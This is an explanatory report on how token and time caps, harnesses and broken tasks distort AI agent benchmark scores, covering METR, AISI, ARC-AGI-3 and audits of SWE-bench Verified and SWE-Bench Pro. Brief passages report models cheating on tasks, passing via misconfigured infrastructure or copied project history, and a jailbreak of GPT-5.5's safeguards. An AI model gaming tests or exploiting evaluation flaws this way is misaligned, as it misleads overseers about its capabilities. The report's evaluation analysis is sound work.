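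Evaluators also count tokens differently. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each step accumulates 200,000 tokens over 100 steps. But if the scaffold sends the whole history to the model at every step, the model processes about 10 million tokens. A "10-million-token budget" could therefore allow about 100 steps if it counts everything the model processes, or 5,000 if it counts only new text. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 total tokens in one place and 64,000 output tokens in another.

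*TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting token use, shows how much token use depends on the harness by comparing the median number of tokens per run on SWE-bench Verified for the same models in two harnesses.

| Model | DeepSeek Harness | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258,100 | 470,700 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 526,000 | 211,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 245,400 | 314,500 |

A cap of 400,000 tokens would cut off more than half of Qwen's runs in the first harness and more than half of Claude's in the second. A step cap would affect Claude similarly in both harnesses, because its median number of calls to the model was almost the same (21 and 22). A budget that was large enough in one setup therefore needs to be checked again in the next.

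### AISI's small and large budgets

AISI has run its cyber tests with both small and large token caps. It caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, and acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. The cap makes results comparable, and without it the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

The effect is clearest on the suite's six longest tasks, which AISI estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap, so the cap caused its failures on that task. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the cap.

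In a separate study with Irregular, an AI security company, AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only after the increase, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. A run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but the total cost is still high because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. On a harder test, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

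Caps affect time horizons especially strongly because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's and METR's data, the minimum number of tokens for a task grows roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the measured horizon because a model raises its horizon by succeeding on long tasks.

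AISI estimates that the 80% time horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The evidence for an increase is convincing, but the 14-hour estimate is shaky. It probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, since the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026.

Keeping the cap constant can also distort the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Someone who saw only the smaller-budget results would underestimate both the current level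 and the speed of progress.

Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost falls as a larger budget allows the first successes, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants to use the agent economically. It can be too low for a safety test, though, because the score may still be rising at that budget and a well-funded attacker could keep paying.

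### When slow servers use up the time

A time limit makes the score depend on the speed of the model's servers. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes for a task that takes it 120 steps. If each step needs 20 seconds for the model's reply and 5 seconds for the command, the agent finishes in 50 minutes. On a busy day, when each reply takes 30 seconds, the same steps would take 70 minutes, so the harness stops the agent after step 102 and the run counts as a failure, even though the agent made the same decisions.

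METR doesn't report how long agents take on its tasks, because the time varies greatly with the provider and the exact setup. Terminal-Bench's maintainers saw large differences in how long Claude Sonnet 5 ran, and the model sometimes reached even the eight-hour limit in version 4.0. Neither group has measured how much slow replies lowered a score.

An evaluator can check whether slow servers caused timeouts by logging, for each step, how long the agent waited for the model and how long its commands ran. If the timed-out runs had unusually slow replies but otherwise resemble the successful ones, slow servers probably caused the failures. The evaluator can fix this by stopping the clock while the agent waits for a reply, or by capping tokens or steps and keeping a long time limit only to catch runs that hang. A strict time limit is fair where speed matters to the user, but the evaluator should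 then name the provider along with the score.

McFadyen and colleagues capped total tokens and allowed 90 minutes for each model reply. They repeated every run that hit the time limit, so their final results contain no such timeouts. With a much shorter limit, rerunning timed-out runs could inflate scores, just as rerunning memory crashes can. ARC Prize published partial figures when timeouts spoiled its o3 test. It now sometimes leaves out a reasoning level that it can't complete reliably, and its policy is to explain why.

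### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can also limit how much an agent remembers. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, so it needs to remember what it has learned. OpenAI looked into the low scores of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves.

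OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's tests of the next model showed a gap in the same direction.

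ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

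| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The Standard runs cost more at every level, so a smaller budget can't explain their lower scores. All the runs cost well over the $10,000 maximum in ARC Prize's testing policy, so a cap in a general policy may not have applied to a particular result.

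The gap between the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from different setups, not an error. ARC Prize knows the cause, describes both harnesses and defends the use of each. It compares models from different companies by their Standard scores because those use the same interface for every model. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it, which OpenAI argues is closer to how people use its models.

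ARC Prize labels the two scores separately, but news coverage often mixed them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was widely repeated, including by The Next Web itself. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

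## Finding broken tasks and environments by reading failed runs

An agent can have enough memory, tokens and time and still fail because the task is impossible as written. Changing the limits on these won't reveal the fault, so someone has to read what the agent did and decide whether the task or the agent caused the failure.

### Choosing and judging failed runs

A large evaluation usually produces too many failed runs to read, so the evaluator has to pick a sample. Good candidates are runs on tasks that a model fails on every attempt even though it often succeeds at others of the same length. METR describes this pattern for GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every attempt,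 it would fail all six of METR's usual runs on only one task in 64, so something other than length must make the always-failed tasks hard for the model. The cause is often a real weakness in the model, but a broken task would produce the same scores.

The reviewer then reads the transcripts and asks whether a competent person with the same instructions and tools could have succeeded. When METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the broken tasks either assumed the agent could do something its setup didn't allow or had ambiguous instructions. A task of the first kind might require looking at a chart when the agent has only a command shell. When the instructions are ambiguous, the transcript may show competent work that the grader rejected, as when agents on Terminal-Bench saved scripts in a reasonable place that the tests didn't check.

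The best evidence that a task is possible is that a person has done it under the same conditions. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the agents, so their successes help check the tasks. But people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks (eight hours or more) in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026. For the other 26, METR relied on estimates of how long a person would need. These long tasks have the least evidence that anyone can finish them, although they matter most for the horizons of the strongest models.

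Hints can help show whether a failed task was broken. The *GPT-5* system card (August 2025) reports results on OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI ran each scenario with and without a rough plan for the model to follow. The main model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the scenarios without the plan and two with it, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved four with it. Those four environments evidently worked, so the unaided failures there were probably genuine. This check is weaker when the instructions are the suspected fault, because a hint may supply the information they left out.

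Finally, the evaluator rescores the model without the faulty tasks. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and five of its 40 failures come from broken ones. Leaving out those five gives 60/95, or 63.2%. This assumes that the model would have passed the five at the same rate as the rest. Repairing and rerunning the five tasks takes more work but removes the need for that assumption, and the resulting score could be anywhere from 60% to 65%.

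### METR's seven problematic tasks

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR manually reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some of the failures seemed genuine and others spurious. METR identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated the final model's time horizon without them. This raised the estimate by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

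Seven tasks out of 170 had such a large effect because of how METR calculates the horizon. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. Leaving aside the different weights METR gives to tasks, each run pulls the curve up or down in proportion to the difference between the result (1 or 0) and the predicted chance of success. A spurious failure therefore lowers the curve most when the model should find the task easy. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% time horizon of around 30 minutes, so a spurious failure on a 30-minute task would pull the curve down about four times as much as one on a 15-hour task, where the curve predicts a success rate of about 20%.

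METR kept 2 hours 42 minutes as its headline figure and reported the longer horizon as a robustness check. It considered the change small compared with the confidence interval, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and said the change didn't affect its risk assessment. The wide interval is only partly reassuring, because much of its width reflects the choice of tasks. That choice could have made the estimate too high or too low, whereas spurious failures can only make it too low.

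METR's projection gives better support for the unchanged risk conclusion. In its worst case, the horizon of OpenAI's models would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR used 20 hours as its upper bound when considering the risks. Adding 28% to the projection gives about 17 hours, still below that bound.

For the headline figure, METR rescored clear cases of cheating as failures, which lowered the horizon, and left in the seven broken tasks with their spurious failures. When it reversed both choices, the estimate was around 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

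A bug in the model itself could have caused failures that reviewing the tasks would not explain. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR collected the published results after this warning, except where it notes an earlier version. Other evaluators who test models before release could also ask the developer about known bugs before attributing failures to the tasks or the model's ability.

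### Why reading only failures raises the score

METR warns that its review is "a highly biased procedure" because METR examined only failed runs. Such a review can remove only tasks that the model failed, so the score can't go down, even if every removal is a mistake.

In an invented example, a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, all of which are sound. A reviewer wrongly judges a tenth of the tasks they read to be broken and removes them. If they read only the 40 failed tasks, they remove four and the score rises to 62.5% (60/96). If they read every task, they also remove six passed tasks and the score stays at 60% (54/90).

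Real faults create the same problem. Instructions can have two reasonable readings, and an agent may happen to choose the one the grader accepts. The task is just as faulty as if the agent had guessed wrong, but it remains in the score because nobody reads the successful run.

An evaluator can reduce the bias by reading a random sample of passed tasks with the same question in mind, and by having reviewers judge the instructions, tools and tests before they know which models passed. Reviewers often need a transcript to notice the fault, but a second person can still decide, without seeing the result, whether to remove the task.

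How much the bias matters depends on the purpose of the score. In a ranking, it's unfair to review one company's failures but not the others'. In a test of dangerous capabilities, a score that is somewhat too high is usually the safer mistake. Publishing both numbers, as METR did, lets readers use the one they need.

### Why the comparison with GPT-5 survived

Raising only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 28% would have changed its comparison with GPT-5, so METR removed the same seven tasks from GPT-5's results. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was about 1.2 times GPT-5's both before and after the removal. The review was biased, but the bias did not affect this ratio because METR applied the same exclusions to both models.

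A lower figure of 2 hours 41 minutes also circulates for GPT-5 without its spurious failures. It dates from the model's release in August 2025 and is an increase of only about 18%. The two increases most likely differ because they come from separate reviews that excluded different failures. METR chose the seven tasks in November from the newer model's runs, after the lower figure had appeared.

METR had another reason to classify failures in the August evaluation. GPT-5 was solving so much of the suite that the remaining failures might all have come from broken tasks, in which case a better model couldn't have scored higher. According to OpenAI, METR found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that those failures were real, so the suite could still measure some improvement. These seven tasks are different from the seven broken ones in November. OpenAI gives GPT-5's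 horizon as around 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

In November, METR estimated how much higher scores could go by building a composite agent, which gets the best result of any agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours with all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic ones. Both figures are too high for any real agent because the composite benefits from every lucky run. But removing those tasks raised the composite's horizon by more than half, compared with 28% for the two real models. As models improve, broken tasks make up a larger share of their failures, so a fault that barely affected earlier models can hold down the scores of later ones.

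Broken tasks matter even more at high levels of reliability. If 2% of the short tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, so nobody could measure a 99% time horizon. METR gives this as one reason it does not report that horizon.

### The task revision behind Time Horizon 1.1

METR revised the whole suite for Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73, which brought the total to 228. Of the updated tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of human working time, and 13 had both. METR says it generally removed or modified tasks because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to exploit, or their scoring had errors.

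In all, METR removed or redefined 55 tasks, almost a third of the old suite. Two months earlier, the review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures had identified seven tasks. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since METR may have changed some tasks that worked, and tasks that are easy to exploit tend to show up in successful runs rather than failed ones. Still, the difference suggests that reading one model's failures finds only some of the faults in a suite. METR had expected to find more spurious failures.

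The new version changed the horizons of different models by very different amounts.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

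GPT-5's increase from 138 to 214 minutes doesn't measure the effect of repairing broken tasks, because METR also revised time estimates and added 73 tasks. A new time estimate changes the horizon even if every run ends as before. If METR decides that a task takes people three hours instead of two, a model that solves it gets credit for a longer task. The added tasks had no earlier scores to correct, but they changed the mix of tasks used to fit the curve. Repairs can also lower a horizon, for example by closing a loophole that had allowed unearned passes.

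METR also changed its harness for this release, but its comparison runs show the effect of the new tasks separately for some models. Moving from the old tasks to the new suite raised o3's horizon by 23% in the old harness and by 53% in the new one, but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in either. Revising the tasks therefore affected o3's result, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

METR didn't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the added tasks in its announcement. For GPT-5, the closest thing to an estimate is the 28% increase from removing the seven problematic tasks. If the repairs had the same effect, they would explain a little over half of the total increase. This is a guess, because METR didn't say how it dealt with those seven tasks or how much the other repairs offset this increase. METR has published the data for both versions, so an outside analyst could try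 to get a better estimate by rescoring the new runs without the 73 added tasks.

The revision also made progress look faster, cutting the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and describes the result as a slight change in what it is measuring. Comparing one model's old horizon with another model's new one therefore mixes results from two different tests. GPT-5's new figure of 214 minutes was still inside its old confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

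The figures in the table also predate a correction to METR's calculations. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Faulty environments in system cards

Developers sometimes report broken environments in their system cards, particularly for cybersecurity tests, which often involve several machines and networks. In an early example, from OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1-preview, a bug stopped the target of one hacking challenge from starting, so the challenge could not be solved as intended. This would normally have caused a spurious failure, but the model obtained the answer through a misconfigured part of the testing infrastructure, which led to an unearned pass.

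OpenAI's later cards show several ways of treating the score after a fault. A December 2025 card, *GPT-5.2-Codex*, gives results for 11 Cyber Range scenarios. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to pass the Leaked Token scenario, but it did so by a route OpenAI hadn't intended. OpenAI counted the pass, which brought the model's combined score to 72.7% (8 of 11). Without it, the score would have been 63.6%, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Even with the extra pass, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was below its High threshold for cyber capability.

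This scoring rule makes the result vulnerable to unearned passes, since one success by an unintended route passes the whole scenario. One crashed run makes little difference because the model has 15 other attempts, but a fault in the environment can affect all 16 and cause a spurious failure.

For the next model, OpenAI repaired Leaked Token and expanded the range to 15 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, from February 2026, reports that the new model failed the repaired scenario, but its results table still lists GPT-5.2-Codex's earlier pass. Without that pass, GPT-5.2-Codex's combined score would have been 46.7% instead of 53.3%. The card's text also credits the earlier success to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although the table shows that model failing. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* still listed the pass and reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had also failed the scenario. The two newer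 models took a different test from GPT-5.2-Codex, but a reader could easily conclude that they had lost an ability it had.

OpenAI handled two other faults in the range better. While testing GPT-5.3-Codex, it found that a logging service exposed secrets that the model was supposed to obtain by other means or not at all. The leak affected two scenarios, EDR Evasion and HTTPS Oracle. OpenAI fixed both and retested the model, which then failed EDR Evasion but passed HTTPS Oracle by the intended route. The published score was 80% (12 of 15), whereas accepting the original successes would have given 86.7%. Discarding both successes without retesting would have understated the score, since the model could solve HTTPS Oracle. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also passed HTTPS Oracle before the repair, and evaluators who find a leak like this should check whether earlier passes relied on it.

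Another scenario, Firewall Evasion, involves a vulnerability from 2025. OpenAI originally intended to let the model search the web for it, but GPT-5.3-Codex had no web access and solved the scenario by probing the service directly. The missing tool made the task harder but not impossible, so a failure there isn't automatically spurious. However, the scenario tested something different from what OpenAI had planned.

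When a developer can't get an environment to work, it may leave out the affected tasks or the whole result. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because it had trouble moving the benchmark to its own infrastructure. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, infrastructure constraints also limited Anthropic to 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, another hacking benchmark. For MLE-Bench, a set of data science competitions, OpenAI gave no score for GPT-5.3-Codex, citing infrastructure problems.

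Setup problems can also prevent a test of a model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a way to make GPT-5.5 produce prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue kept the Institute from verifying that the final version worked. The Institute's finding therefore applies to the earlier safeguards.

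In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious setup fault in some of its cyber tests. Environments that should have been sealed off had internet access, so agents could reach real systems as well as the simulated targets. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and traced three incidents to the evaluation environment of Irregular, a security company that also works with OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Forkast, a news site, describes the cause as a misconfiguration. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it identified the suspicious transcripts. Internet access can affect a score because it gives the agent resources the test was meant to withhold, but no published score is known to have been revised as a result.

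## Coding tests that reject correct solutions

METR's review found seven faulty tasks in a suite of 170. Audits of two widely used coding benchmarks have since found 82 faulty tasks in one and at least 200 in the other. The main reason is that a programmer wrote the tests to check one particular change to a piece of software, and the benchmark uses them to grade every other way of making that change.

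### How a pull request becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs in *issues*. To fix a bug, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed code change that often includes new tests. Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects with the pull request that fixed it.

The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees, and the patch must pass all of them. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

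Most rejections of correct solutions come from the tests for the fix itself, because their author already knew what the fix looked like. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user asked for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. An agent can make the diagrams show the right types and still score 0, because the tests stop with an import error if its function has any other name.

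The pylint task had already passed one round of screening. In 2024, OpenAI identified overly specific tests and vague issue descriptions as two of the main problems with SWE-bench. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them, including the pylint task, as SWE-bench Verified.

### OpenAI's four faults

In its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind, OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. One is the *overly strict test*, which enforces an implementation detail that the prompt doesn't specify, like the function name in the pylint task.

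An *underspecified prompt* omits a requirement that the hidden tests check and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues with the same function. The tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

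A *misleading prompt* points the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

*Low-coverage tests* check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass, whereas the other faults cause correct solutions to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a new cache (a temporary store of data) but tests only its error handling. A cache that never stores or finds anything would pass.

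Repairing weak tests can make them too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified. Its developers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to the way the original fix worked. After these changes, the added tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

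### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

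OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these 138 problems (59.4%). About 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behaviour the description didn't mention, and seven had other faults.

If no model could fairly pass any of those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model had passed about 405, so it seemed to have only about 13 more to gain. If so, a model could have become much better at programming without scoring much higher.

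A model could still score above 83.6%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. Its training data had evidently included information about later versions of Django.

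Suppose the model with 405 passes also got 31 of them from the 82 faulty problems. It would then have solved 374 of the 418 sound problems, or 89.5%, with 44 left to solve rather than 13. The warning from the ceiling calculation still holds, but the calculation can't show how much room was left.

Strict tests also favor models that have seen the original fix in training. In the Django case, such a model could supply the name the tests require, while an equally capable model would have to guess it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

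### Why the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 297, were flawed. If the tests for all of these tasks rejected correct solutions, the highest fair score would be about 41%, roughly half of what the best model had achieved.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing them because o3 kept failing them. Tests that reject correct solutions are a common reason for repeated failure, so the fault rate among these problems can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit supports a figure of at least 82 faulty problems in the full 500, or 16.4%. The other 362 problems may have faults too, such as weak tests or a strict test that o3 happened to satisfy. Epoch AI had described the benchmark as having a relatively low error rate, which could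 be true overall even if most of the hardest problems are faulty.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated what share of all 500 tasks had overly strict tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and the tests for each task, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests.

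The two models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, and they flagged hard tasks far more often than easy ones. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved. The error rate an audit reports therefore depends heavily on which tasks it covers.

Aggarwal and Hu also tried to find out how many correct patches these tests had rejected. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' requirements where the issues left details open, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests.

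Some of that increase comes from making the tests easier. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a case that the original test was right to check.

Counting every newly passing patch as a success would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the regrading isn't fully independent of the flags.

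*Longtail-SWE* (2026) gives a smaller but more direct example from another benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three patches that made a function accept an additional data format, as the task asked. The same three patches failed the original tests and passed the repaired ones.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, designed SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public set has 731 tasks, and the original fixes average 107 lines of code. Issues written for fellow developers often leave things out, so Scale AI had people add a clearer problem statement and a list of requirements. According to the conference summary of *SWE-Bench Pro*, an engineer reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that a solution was possible.

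When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It had checked whether models had memorised the new benchmark's solutions, but its announcement doesn't mention an audit of the tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published an audit. An automated filter had checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

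In one review, AI agents examined each task with access to its code. They could run the tests and check whether the project's conventions resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

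The two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They disagreed on some of the others because the types overlap. For example, the fault in the pylint task could be a test that is too strict about an arbitrary function name, or a prompt that should have given the name. The reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

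It is unclear whether the 37 flagged tasks that the engineers didn't count as broken are sound, because OpenAI says that "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. OpenAI also doesn't describe any closer review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

### How models pass broken tasks

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, which is more than the number of tasks left after removing the broken ones, so some passes must have come from broken tasks.

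| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Minimum passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |
| Minimum passes on tasks with other faults | about 26 | about 36 |

These minimums assume that the model solved every other task, so the true numbers are probably higher. Anthropic itself reported the 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, according to Wombatech, a site that collects benchmark results.

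Low-coverage tests partly explain how the model passed broken tasks, since this fault makes a task easier to pass. But even if the model passed every task with low-coverage tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults.

An agent can pass an overly strict test by making the same choice as the original programmer, which happens often because both tend to follow the same conventions. In four of the validation tasks that counted as sound, Aggarwal and Hu's judges noticed arbitrary requirements, such as an exact error message or the order of a list, but nearly all the top submissions met them anyway. Remembering the original fix can also help an agent pass, although OpenAI found less evidence of this on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Some agents copied the fix from the project's stored history.

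An agent can still earn a pass on a broken task if it fixes the bug and happens to choose the name the tests expect. Subtracting all the passes on broken tasks would penalize that agent for the benchmark's mistake. The audit shows that the 80.3% figure is unreliable, but not whether it's too high or too low.

Scores have continued to rise since the audit. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, quotes a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If that figure covers the same 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks classified as broken in the agent-assisted review, or at least 175 of the 249 that the engineers classified as broken. Either most of these tasks were passable all along, or newer models have become better at supplying details that the instructions leave out.

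### Other audits and Scale AI's repairs

Others had found these problems before OpenAI did. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent reviewer who had checked 100 random tasks urged developers not to switch to it, because many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a bug that the project later fixed. Another independent auditor checked the whole public set and found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. The auditor reported this in the benchmark's GitHub repository but got no reply.

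Scale AI responded with a revised benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Morph dates to 22 September 2026. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total.

That figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 247 of the 480 tasks, the main problem was in the grading software or the container. For example, the old grader sometimes couldn't install the hidden tests if the agent had edited the same sample file, even when every correct fix required that edit. This caused 44 failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. Another 43 tasks had instructions that gave away the solution or were classed as miscellaneous. The remaining 190 had unstated requirements, contradictions or insufficient tests, which roughly match OpenAI's four faults.

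Two research groups outside both companies have also screened the public set. Aggarwal and Hu applied their two judges to it. To get reliable tests for a new benchmark, *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to rate the official tests from 0 to 100 and kept only tasks whose tests scored at least 80.

| Review of SWE-Bench Pro | Faults counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | Any of its four types | 200 | 27% |
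| OpenAI, engineers | Any of its four types | 249 | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues | Unstated requirements, contradictions, insufficient tests | 190 | 26% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Overly strict tests | 258 | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Test quality below the threshold | 270 | 37% |

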